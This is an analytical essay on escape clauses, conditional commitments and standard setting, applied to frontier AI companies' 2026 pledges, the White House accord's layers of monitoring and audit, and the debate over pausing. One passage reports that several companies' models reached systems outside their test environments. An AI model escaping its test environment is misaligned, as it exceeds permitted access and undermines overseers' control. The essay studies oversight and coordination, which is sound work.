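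Deeper agreements had more escape provisions. In a model that accounted for members' wealth, trade and type of government, moving from the shallowest agreement to the deepest raised the chance of having all four provisions by 63 percentage points, with a margin of error from 52 to 71. The deepest agreements also gave members about eight more years to phase out their tariffs.

This could mean that negotiators are willing to promise more when they have a way out. It could also mean that a demanding agreement alarms more industries, which then lobby for exceptions. Baccini and colleagues did not test which came first, but they suspect the second explanation, because governments usually announce how ambitious a trade agreement will be long before they negotiate its exceptions. If they are right, the escape clauses resemble the safeguards that the American military chiefs demanded in 1963. The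 clauses may have been needed to get an ambitious agreement accepted, but they did not lead negotiators to aim higher.

The link was weaker among democracies because even their shallow agreements had many escape clauses, with an average of 2.88 of the four provisions, compared with 1.95 for other countries. In deep agreements, both averaged about 3.6. Baccini and colleagues suggest that voters punish politicians for visible taxes such as tariffs, so democratic governments prefer less visible ways to protect an industry. If so, some escape clauses serve to hide protection rather than to help a treaty last through bad years.

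Negotiators also limited the escape provisions they added. For example, some agreements allowed emergency tariffs only during a transition period, or set a minimum margin below which a country could not call a low price dumping. An agreement with all four escape provisions was 83 percentage points more likely to have at least one such limit than an agreement with none. This fits Rosendorff and Milner's argument that escape must be possible but not free, although the limits Baccini and colleagues counted restricted the use of escape provisions rather than requiring payment.

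A deep treaty commitment may change little about what members do. Most WTO members could raise their tariffs well above current levels without breaking their commitments, and some could more than double the protection they give, according to *How States Ration Flexibility* (2011). Comparing what members do with what they would have done without an agreement is therefore a better measure of its effect than counting their commitments.

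### Do members keep their promises?

There is less evidence on compliance than on joining or depth. Kucik and Reinhardt's finding about lower tariffs is encouraging, but a country could cut its tariffs and use anti-dumping duties instead. According to Kucik, critics of escape clauses see little more than this exchange of one trade barrier for another.

Bown and Crowley (2013) report that anti-dumping and emergency measures covered between 4 and 6 per cent of the product categories that the United States imported in the years they studied. The government used these measures more when imports from a particular country had recently grown quickly, as theory predicts. The exceptions therefore applied to few product categories, though these may have been the ones where the United States would have found it hardest to keep its promise.

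The evidence from human rights treaties is more mixed. Several allow a government to suspend certain rights in an emergency. Helfer describes research covering 1976 to 2007, which found that stable democracies with strong courts were the most likely to use these clauses. They usually said which rights they were suspending and for how long. Another study found that autocracies violated more rights during declared emergencies, including rights that the treaties never allow a government to suspend, but found no such increase in democracies. The clause may explain little of this difference, because courts and voters already restrained the democracies. An agreement between AI developers would face the same problem if the companies most willing to abuse an escape clause also had the weakest outside oversight.

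Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises a systematic review of 224 studies that measured treaties' effects. Only trade and finance treaties consistently made progress towards their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security showed no measurable effect overall.

The review didn't test whether escape clauses, which are common in trade agreements, explain why those agreements do better. Trade agreements differ from other treaties in many ways. For example, a country whose exporters lose a market notices quickly and can retaliate, whereas a government that mistreats its own citizens may not harm other governments. Helfer cites a random sample of 142 treaties in which almost all the human rights agreements had a withdrawal clause and more than half of the security agreements had none. Neither group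 showed a measurable effect in the review, so a right to leave does not seem to be enough to make a treaty work.

In the treaties outside trade and finance, the review also tested enforcement and procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results, which is discouraging for a slowdown agreement that relies on publishing test results. But selection could affect this finding too, because governments may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already expect to keep.

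### The European Union's 20 and 30 per cent

Escape clauses let a party do less than it promised, while a conditional pledge states how much more a party will do if others act. The European Union made the best-known conditional pledge before the Copenhagen climate summit of December 2009.

In 2007 EU leaders promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 20 per cent below their 1990 level by 2020 whatever other countries did, and to raise the cut to 30 per cent if others made a comparable effort. By the end of 2008 the EU had put the 20 per cent cut into law, EUbusiness reported. The European Commission (2009) then set out the conditions for the 30 per cent cut. Other developed countries had to make "comparable reductions", and the more advanced developing countries had to make "appropriate contributions". The EU wanted developing countries as a group to keep their 2020 emissions 15 to 30 per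 cent below forecast levels, according to EUbusiness.

The others were a long way from meeting these conditions. The industrialised countries' offers then added up to only a 9 to 16.5 per cent cut (edie, *EU puts cards on table in Copenhagen run-up*). At Copenhagen no other major industrial power matched the EU (TerraDaily, *EU cools rhetoric on deeper unilateral emissions cuts*). In January 2010 the EU repeated both halves of its offer in a draft letter to the United Nations (Insurance Journal, *European Union Maintains Current Carbon Emissions Offer*, 2010). When the Commission raised deeper cuts again that spring, French and German ministers objected to moving without the others. The offer was still open before the Durban summit in late 2011, and the EU's lead negotiator said that relaxing the conditions was "politically not on the cards" (Eco-Business, *EU 30 pct CO2 cut still on offer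 for climate talks*).

The condition meant that the EU never had to make the larger cut alone, but it did not persuade the others to join. One likely reason is that the EU offered too little in return. Suppose a country has to cut three more tonnes to persuade the EU to cut one. Each tonne costs 50 to cut and is worth 20 to that country wherever the cut happens. The country would spend 150 and gain 80, so it does better by refusing. The EU would have to cut at least 4.5 tonnes, instead of one, to make the exchange worthwhile. Such a country is in a prisoner's dilemma, so reassurance alone would not persuade it.

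The unconditional part also had problems. CAN Europe's *Europe’s -20% emissions target is far too weak* (2009) argued that the 20 per cent target would need virtually no effort, and that the EU should not wait for countries whose cuts were more demanding than its own. CAN Europe wanted deeper cuts, so it had reason to call the target easy. But if it was right, the unconditional pledge was a low-regret commitment, so it gave other governments little evidence of the EU's resolve.

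Governments could also argue for years about whether a cut was "comparable", since a country's wealth, population and past emissions all affect the answer. The offer named no independent judge, so the EU could always say the others had not done enough. The offer might have failed even with better wording, because other governments had their own political reasons for refusing. One failed offer is not enough to tell which of these problems mattered most.

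### Pledges that wait for help

Conditional pledges became common under the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which each country writes its own climate plan. *Conditional Nationally Determined Contributions in Paris Agreements* (Pauw, Castro and colleagues, 2019) analysed 168 plans submitted by June 2019. About four in five of these plans (136) depended at least partly on outside support, according to *Uncertainty about conditional NDCs heightens risks to the Paris Agreement* (Climate Policy, 2019).

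Unlike the EU's, most of these conditions concern money, technology or training from richer countries, not whether other countries also cut their emissions. A poor country that makes such a pledge is mainly stating what it needs in order to act. The condition protects the country from paying for a transition it can't afford, but doesn't assure it that anyone else will cut emissions.

According to Devpolicy's *Conditions and risks attached* (2019), the conditions on pledges could attract more support to countries that have contributed little to global emissions, or they could become the agreement's "Achilles heel" if rich countries do not pay. The conditions were often poorly defined, so a donor could not tell how much money would secure a given emissions cut, and a country that missed its target could blame the donors.

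None of this shows whether conditional pledges lead to larger cuts. Comparing countries with and without such pledges would raise the selection problem again, because the countries that ask for help are mostly poorer. A fairer test would compare similar countries that received different amounts of support for reasons unrelated to their climate plans.

### Waiting for enough members

A minimum-participation rule brings a treaty into force only when enough countries have ratified it, so every country's commitment is conditional on the same threshold. Helfer counts such rules among the ways a treaty can reduce its members' risk.

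The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, needed at least 11 ratifications to take effect, from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals in 1986. Anyone could check whether this condition had been met, which was not true of the EU's condition. The consumption threshold also meant that small consumers could not bring the treaty into force by themselves. Unlike the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, the protocol did not name any country that had to join.

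A minimum participation rule that requires less than full membership stops protecting the agreement from free-riders once the treaty is in force, because any further country can enjoy the benefits without joining. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by restricting members' trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out. In the hunters' terms, the minimum protected early joiners by raising S, and the trade rule lowered T by making it less attractive to stay out once others had joined. A trade penalty of 0.5 without a minimum would lower the hunters' threshold from 67 to 57 per cent. Adding the minimum would remove the remaining fear of joining alone.

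The Montreal Protocol has phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*. It also had advantages its drafters did not create, since a few companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change also had a minimum-participation rule, requiring 55 countries, including industrialised ones responsible for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It took more than seven years to come into force, and global emissions kept rising afterwards. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, it did not restrict trade with countries that stayed out.

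## How do standards bodies reach agreement when members can go it alone?

Rival companies often cooperate without any treaty by adopting a common technical standard, a set of design rules that lets their products work together. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) estimates that a typical laptop uses between 250 and 500 such standards. Companies negotiate many of them in voluntary organisations that usually can't force anyone to use the result. Any member can leave and sell its own design instead.

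Adopting a standard resembles a stag hunt because a firm benefits only if others adopt the standard too. If two firms build to the same design, their customers can exchange files or calls, and both firms sell more. A firm that switches alone pays to redesign its product, but its customers gain nobody to connect to. Each firm therefore keeps its own design as a fallback, and its factories, patents and existing customers usually give that design some value.

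However, firms often have several possible standards to choose from. Each firm may prefer its own, because it could collect royalties, avoid a costly redesign or reach the market first. So the firms have to agree on whose design to use, as well as trust each other to adopt it.

### Negotiate, race, or do both

In *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, Farrell and Saloner (1988) compared three ways for firms to settle on a common standard. In a committee, firms talk before making any choice they can't reverse. In a market race, they don't talk, and one firm hopes to launch first and have the others follow. In a hybrid, they negotiate but may also launch alone.

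A simplified example shows how the three work. Suppose that if two firms adopt the same design, its owner gets 6 and the other firm gets 3. If they adopt different designs, each gets 0. They have two rounds to decide, and waiting doesn't reduce their payoffs.

In the committee, each of two firms either insists on its own design or gives way. If exactly one gives way, the other's design becomes the standard. Otherwise they meet again, and if the second meeting also fails, they go their separate ways. Suppose a firm gains 6 if its own design becomes the standard, 3 if the other firm's does, and 0 if they never agree. At the second meeting, insisting and giving way are equally good for a firm if the other gives way one time in three, because insisting then offers a one-third chance of 6 and giving way offers a two-thirds chance of 3, both worth 2 on average. At the first meeting, each firm expects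 that 2 if they don't agree, so it gives way only one time in five.

In the market race, each firm either launches its design or waits. If one launches, the other follows. If both launch at once, they are left with incompatible products. By the same kind of calculation, each firm launches 57 per cent of the time in the first round. In the hybrid, the firms can launch before either of the two meetings.

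| Route | Settled in the first round, for better or worse | Firms end up compatible | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | 32% | 62% | 2.80 |
| Market race | 82% | 57% | 2.57 |
| Hybrid | 80% | 66% | 2.98 |

Farrell and Saloner found the same pattern. The committee is slower than the market but produces a common standard more often, and it works better when its members can also act alone. In the example, a firm whose rival launches first still gets 3 by following, which is more than the 2.8 it could expect from the committee, where a long argument may end without agreement.

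A firm that launches alone here is inviting the other to join it on a common design, so this result is consistent with the earlier finding that a better outside option makes cooperation harder. Agreement becomes less likely when firms can do well without a common standard. If each firm could earn 2 with its own incompatible design instead of 0, the chance of ending up compatible would fall to about 40 per cent, with or without the right to launch. An AI developer that adopts a strict testing method and publishes it is similarly inviting others to join it, while one that leaves a slowdown to train a larger model is abandoning cooperation.

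A simple model can understate one drawback of the hybrid. Van Wegberg (2003), in *The grand coalition versus competing coalitions*, notes that members may rush products to market to pressure the committee. The committee may then have to decide quickly, before too many members have committed to incompatible designs.

### Consensus when the stakes rise

Most standards committees decide by consensus, which usually means much more than a simple majority but less than unanimity. Members who dislike a proposal can at least delay it. Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, studied what happens to this process when the result suddenly becomes commercially important, using the case of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards the Internet runs on.

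The IETF's first meeting, in 1986, drew 21 government-funded researchers. As the Internet became commercial, companies joined, and the private-sector share of participants rose from 55 per cent in 1993 to 80 per cent by late 2001. Simcoe called this share the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Decisions took longer over the period, although the rules hardly changed.

To allow for the possibility that the work had become more difficult, Simcoe compared proposed standards with documents that the same committees published without endorsing. Both kinds went through the same review, but only the standards specified what companies should build. In an earlier draft of the paper, *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2008), each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added 5 to 8 days to the time a standard took. A rise of 25 points would add four to seven months to a process that averaged about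 two years. The unendorsed documents showed little or no such delay.

Committees choose which documents to endorse, so the comparison isn't a true experiment, although the result held when Simcoe tried to correct for that choice. Some of the delay may have been useful. Standards that went through more revisions were cited more later, but perhaps only because companies fight harder over important standards.

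In Simcoe's model, members hold out for longer than is good for the group only if the winner gains more than the losers and can't easily compensate them. Standards bodies discourage cash payments, partly for fear of competition law, so the losers have to settle for technical concessions or cheaper licences.

The unendorsed documents also gave the IETF a smaller agreement to fall back on. Engineers who couldn't win consensus could still publish their idea for others to try. One proposal for managing congestion on the network was first published this way and later became a proposed standard, so the smaller agreement was a step towards the larger one. Another proposal went through 48 revisions but was only ever published without endorsement.

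In Farrell and Simcoe's model of consensus, each side knows more than the other about how good its own proposal is. A firm with a strong proposal has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer. The better design therefore tends to win, but holding out delays agreement. They find that a neutral outsider who ends the deadlock by imposing a standard often improves the result, even if the outsider knows little about the technology. This can work partly because when both sides have held out for a long time, both proposals are probably good, so choosing the wrong one does less harm.

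### One war settled, one fought out

In 1997 two camps were selling modems that could receive 56 kilobits a second over an ordinary telephone line. A modem reached that speed only if the customer's Internet provider had equipment from the same camp, and otherwise it dropped to about 33. Many people put off buying, and sales disappointed both sides. The two camps turned to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, which issued a standard in early 1998 that combined elements of both designs. Sales then rose sharply. Each camp had tried its fallback of selling alone and found it worth little, which made compromise easier.

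Video disc makers agreed on the DVD but not on its successor. In the 1990s, Sony and Philips backed one high-capacity disc, and Toshiba and Time Warner backed another. As van Wegberg recounts, they merged the two into the DVD, though disagreements over the format delayed the first products. For the next generation, Sony's camp backed Blu-ray and Toshiba's backed HD DVD, and each set up its own organisation to promote its format. Sony put a Blu-ray player in its PlayStation console, and film studios took sides. Toshiba abandoned HD DVD in February 2008, leaving people who had bought HD DVD players with an obsolete format.

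Some of the same companies were on opposite sides both times, so the nature of the product can't fully explain why the results differed. The PlayStation may explain the difference, because it let Sony put its format into millions of homes without Toshiba's consent. Farrell and Simcoe also warn that separate organisations can make each side more committed to its position when the market has room for only one winner.

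A coalition can be more stable when its members have a worse fallback. In early 1988 AT&T, which owned the Unix operating system, agreed to develop it further with Sun Microsystems. IBM, DEC and five other computer makers feared that this would put them permanently behind, so they founded the Open Software Foundation to produce a rival version. *Economic Issues in Computer Interface Standardization* (Saloner, 1988) suggests that the largest of these firms were nearly indifferent about taking part, because they still had profitable systems of their own. They might leave if a few decisions went against them, but if the foundation failed they would face AT&T's version, so competition from AT&T made the foundation more cohesive.

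### Protection against later demands

A firm that adopts someone else's design risks being charged much more for it later. Suppose a standard includes a patented component worth $2 more per device than the next best alternative. Before anyone adopts the standard, the patent's owner can't charge more than $2 per device. Once manufacturers have redesigned their products around the component, switching away might cost them $10 per device, so the owner could charge up to $12. A cautious manufacturer that expects this will not adopt the standard.

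Many standards bodies require members to disclose patents that a standard depends on and to license them on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. Some require members to license them for free. These promises protect firms that adopt the standard but give nothing to a firm that keeps its own design. They are therefore closer to protecting a lone cooperator than to improving the outside option, although they protect adopters from what the patent owner might do later, not from the risk that others won't adopt the standard.

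Farrell and Simcoe point out that a promise to license patents on "reasonable" terms is hard to enforce, and that a standards body can't bind a patent owner who never joined. Patents that members disclose to standards bodies also end up in court unusually often. A promise to charge nothing leaves less to argue about. Xerox researchers used a standards body to give away Ethernet, which still connects most wired office computers, and so gave up the chance to exploit its adopters later.

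AT&T's handling of Unix shows what can happen when adopters lack such a promise. AT&T had once practically given Unix away, and other firms built their own products on it. In 1988 the company tightened its licences and restricted changes to the code, which Saloner lists among the reasons its rivals organised against it.

A slowdown among AI developers might need similar promises. For example, a company that shares details of its safety methods with an inspector may want assurance that rivals can't use those details to catch up. Such promises would need more exact terms than "reasonable".

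### Joining in part

A committee can also bring in cautious members by requiring less of them. It may agree on a framework and leave disputed details open, or make some features optional. IETF standards, for example, use the fixed terms "must", "should" and "may" for features that are required, recommended and optional. A firm can then adopt the core and keep some of what makes its product different.

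When parts of a standard are optional, two products can both meet it and still not work together. Members can also use the optional parts to take control of the standard. Van Wegberg cites a claim that Microsoft would adopt a rival's successful technology and then add features that worked only with its own products. Once users relied on those features, Microsoft controlled what had been a shared design.

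Compatibility with older versions protects people who have already invested in them. When IBM introduced its System/360 computers in 1964, it made them partly compatible with its earlier machines so existing customers could switch gradually. Without that compatibility, customers would have had to abandon their old software at once and trust that enough new software would follow.

Support for an old version can also be a weakness. When a web browser connects to a site, the two first agree on a version of the encryption protocol that both support. If one seems to support only an old version, the other may accept it so that people with old equipment can still connect. An attacker who can interfere with the connection may make each side appear out of date to the other, so that both fall back to a version with known flaws even though both support the new one. In 2014, researchers at Google showed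 that attackers could exploit a version from 1996 in this way.

Security engineers call this a downgrade attack, and they have two main defences. The browser and the site can check afterwards that they both saw the same offers, which exposes any interference. They can also set a date after which they refuse the old version, though this cuts off some users.

The same problem could affect a safety agreement that accepts weaker tests from developers who can't yet run the full ones. A developer that prefers weaker tests could claim it isn't ready. The drafters could ask for proof and let the exception expire, as the engineers do.

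### The EU's backstop for missing standards

The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but leaves much of the technical detail to standards. A company that follows an officially recognised European standard (a "harmonised standard") is legally presumed to comply. Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing these standards through a joint committee.

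As a fallback, the Act also lets the European Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver a standard that doesn't meet the request or adequately protect fundamental rights. This is allowed only if no suitable standard is expected within a reasonable time. A company may depart from the specifications if it can show its own solution is at least as good, and the Commission must withdraw them once a recognised standard covers the same requirements. The Commission's role resembles that of the outsider who breaks a deadlock in Farrell and Simcoe's model.

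The standards ran very late. In May 2023 the Commission asked for them by the end of April 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, including having small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts and skipping a final vote on drafts that had already passed an earlier one. Even then they were aiming for the last quarter of 2026, about a year and a half after the original deadline and after most of the high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026.

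The EU responded with an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

There is little evidence that the threat of common specifications sped up the committee. The Commission already had the power to adopt them when the committee missed its first deadline, but gave it more time. The emergency measures came ten months before companies were due to face legal duties without standards to guide them. That prospect probably put more pressure on the committee than the threat of common specifications did. There is also no good evidence that the threat slowed the work. The committee had to start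 before the Act was final and turn fundamental rights into technical requirements, which few standards engineers had done before.

The postponement may have weakened the backstop, however. A company that dislikes the duties has reason to help the committee finish if it fears that officials will otherwise write specifications without it. If a missing standard instead means the duties start later, the same company gains from delay. The Commission's original proposal, in November 2025, would have strengthened the incentive to stall by starting the duties only once standards or other guidance were ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as a limit. Fixed dates give members less to gain by stalling, unless they expect another postponement.

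### Signing one chapter of a code

The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, had a different fallback. Companies could show they complied by following a voluntary code of practice. If the code wasn't ready or adequate by 2 August 2025, the Commission could impose common rules. The code was due in May 2025 and appeared on 10 July, about ten weeks late but before the August deadline.

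The comparison with the high-risk standards is suggestive, although the code was shorter and covered a narrower subject. Unlike the standards, the code was drafted by independent experts after they consulted about a thousand participants, so no company could block it by withholding consent. The Open Software Foundation made a similar choice in 1988, when it let its own staff select technology instead of waiting for consensus. Saloner expected this to be faster, but warned that firms that lose such decisions have less reason to stay than firms that agreed to them.

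OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others signed the whole code, but Meta refused, saying it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, one of three. It called the rest harmful to innovation and objected particularly to the copyright rules.

Signing only part of the code did not exempt xAI from anything, because the Act's transparency and copyright duties apply whether or not a company signs. xAI has to show that it meets those duties in some other way, and Meta has to do the same for every duty the code covers. A company therefore gains little by picking the chapters it likes. Without those legal duties, a code with optional chapters could end up with every signatory promising only what it already did.

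The option to sign a single chapter probably helped safety. Given its complaints about copyright, xAI might have refused to sign, as Meta did, if the only choice had been the whole code or nothing. But the option could also have led a company that would reluctantly have accepted all three chapters to sign only one. Among the leading developers, only xAI used the option, so any loss of this kind was small.

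## What do AI companies promise to do alone, and what only if others join?

The legal duties behind the EU's code apply to a company whether or not it signs. No comparable duty requires an AI company to slow down, so a slowdown depends on what the companies have promised, and on which of those promises still apply when rivals promise nothing.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever other companies did. In the hunters' terms, it accepted in advance S, the payoff for cooperating alone. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026.

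By June 2026 it instead expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is weaker than a promise, because a company that wrongly predicts its own behaviour hasn't broken its word. The statement also leaves unclear who decides which developers count as near the frontier. In January the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had spoken of a pause by all their competitors. Under that wording, a single small company could prevent a pause by refusing to join.

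OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have conditions, but theirs work more like escape clauses. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets out the safeguards that a highly capable model needs, but OpenAI may relax them if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. Under its 2025 versions, the company's adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones.

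Both clauses protect a company from being the only careful one, and both let the company itself judge whether its rivals' behaviour justifies doing less. One careless developer could lower everyone's standards, because each company that relaxes its safeguards gives the next one a reason to follow. OpenAI has to announce such a change, which at least makes it hard for the company to relax its safeguards quietly.

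OpenAI's 2018 charter went further, promising that OpenAI would stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Keeping this promise would end a race instead of slowing it, but OpenAI would decide whether a rival was close enough and careful enough. In late 2026, OpenAI was still competing with every other leading developer.

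### From a staff statement to a White House accord

*Pacing the Frontier* did not commit the employees who signed it in July, or their employers, to anything. But the signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Such common knowledge has some value in a stag hunt, because each hunter needs to know that his partner wants the stag and that his partner knows he wants it too. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

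Amodei's September plan has three steps, and only the first binds Anthropic now. Under that step, outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, get ongoing access similar to an employee's. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess finished models and the training process. His list of their tasks doesn't include stopping a training run. The second step would set common standards and limits on the rate of progress for companies in democracies, so it depends on those companies and their governments. The third depends on governments elsewhere.

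Admitting evaluators does little to protect Anthropic if it slows down alone. It mainly helps Anthropic's rivals, who would find it easier to believe that Anthropic had slowed. But Anthropic loses little if nobody copies the step, which also prepares for a conditional commitment that would be worthless if nobody could check it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators by November.

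On 29 September, seventeen days after the four company heads endorsed a slower pace, six companies signed a common text, but it was about safety controls, not pace. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name that Trump prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

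1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. This includes making sure that they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

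The signatories commit to these measures whatever their rivals do. The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the signatories commit to them whether or not that happens. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

The accord was easier to agree on than a slowdown would have been, because a company loses little ground by auditing its models when a rival doesn't. It also came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments, so each already had reasons to tighten its controls. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. But an auditor who assesses a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator who works there every day.

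*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told journalists the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The accord can be treated as a first step by a company that wants binding limits, or as a reason not to go further by an official who doesn't.

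OpenAI's clearest restraint that autumn didn't depend on its rivals either. It shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because the model fell short of company standards in tests of alignment (making an AI system pursue what people intend), according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Altman also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu reports, though the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. If public shareholders would press OpenAI to keep racing, staying private could make it easier for its leaders to slow down.

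### Six weeks and fourteen days

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had decided on its own to postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei explains that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. No incident prompted the delay, which Amodei called very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

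Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after it develops a new frontier model, it won't use that model to improve the next one. Amodei would like the law to require all frontier companies to observe such a period, initially for 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated how long each measure would postpone dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), its median estimate for the six-week delay is only two to three days, though it thinks this is slightly too low. Most progress continues during the delay because Anthropic's researchers can do their other work.

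| Measure | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians from one group's model, and they are very uncertain. Still, they suggest that the less publicized promise could do several times as much as the widely reported delay, if Anthropic keeps it up. The company has called that promise an experiment, so ending it would not break its word.

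The estimates also affect what rivals can infer from the delay. Giving up six weeks of a lead of a few months would be strong evidence that a company cares a great deal about safety. The evidence is much weaker if the delay sets Anthropic back only a few days, although releasing a model later may also cost it sales. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick, now that Amodei had spoken so publicly. Embedded evaluators could settle the question because they can see what the company's computers are doing.

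Amodei believes AI can be built safely, but he also promises that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". This promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, so it partly restores the commitment the company dropped in February. It is harder to check than the old policy, though, because outsiders could try to verify whether specific safety measures were in place, but they can't verify what Anthropic's leaders believe.

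| Commitment | What applies whatever rivals do | What depends on others | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's statement, June 2026 | Nothing | Slowing or pausing | Nobody named |
| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, 2025 | Safeguards, until the company invokes the exception | Keeping the safeguards at full strength | The company |
| Amodei's plan, September 2026 | Embedded evaluators | Limits on pace | Evaluators check conduct; nobody named for pace |
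| White House accord, September 2026 | Controls, audits and board oversight | Nothing | Auditors and the company's own board |
| Anthropic's steps, November 2026 | A six-week delay and a 14-day waiting period | Longer waiting periods, through a law for all | Anthropic |

### When slowing down together may be illegal

Competition law may be one reason companies have limited their own pace but not agreed on a common limit. Amodei said in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies that agree to delay better products can look like a cartel.

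Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its members should not compete on price because cheap work would endanger the public. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike the carmakers, AI developers would be agreeing to do more for safety. But an agreement to slow down would also spare them some of the cost of competing, and a court would have to decide which purpose mattered.

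These rules apply to agreements, so they pose little risk to a company that stops alone. A public offer to slow down if others do is riskier. In 2006 Valassis, an American publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, settled a Federal Trade Commission case after it used a call with investors to tell its only rival the terms on which it would stop cutting prices. An offer to improve safety is very different from an offer to raise prices, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against making it precise. Competition law therefore makes it harder to write conditional commitments clearly enough to work.

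A government can remove this obstacle by ordering the slowdown itself. In November Amodei proposed a law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and pacing. Such a law would apply to all American frontier developers, so none would fall behind the others by slowing down, though they could still fall behind foreign rivals. Until such a law passes, each company can limit its own pace but can't safely promise its competitors much.

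### The dispute over stopping first

In autumn 2026, people who take the dangers of AI very seriously disagreed over whether a careful company should stop without waiting for others. The American essayist Scott Alexander argued against stopping alone in *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", which Alexander uses for the view that careful companies should stop, their worried employees should quit, and worried countries should restrict AI, whatever their rivals do. He objects that this view comes with "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*).

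Alexander wants a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, but he also wants to preserve a fallback, Plan C. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), an essay by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes Plan C. In this plan, companies that care about alignment first race ahead of those that don't. When AI is about to become dangerously powerful, the careful companies agree on a pause among themselves. They use their lead to make one AI as safe as they can, and release it just before the others catch up.

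Plan C is an agreement among fewer parties, and for less time, than a worldwide pause. Alexander has since confirmed that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most careful companies, in a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). He accepts that these companies might fail to agree on a pause.

One premise of Alexander's case is that a worldwide pause probably won't happen, and therefore much of humanity's chance of a good outcome depends on the fallback. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who covers AI closely, accepts this and calls it Alexander's strongest point. The AI Futures Project also has a fallback. It wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate, and to resume only if the talks fail, and then as slowly as possible. Both sides therefore want a fallback but disagree about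 when to start using it.

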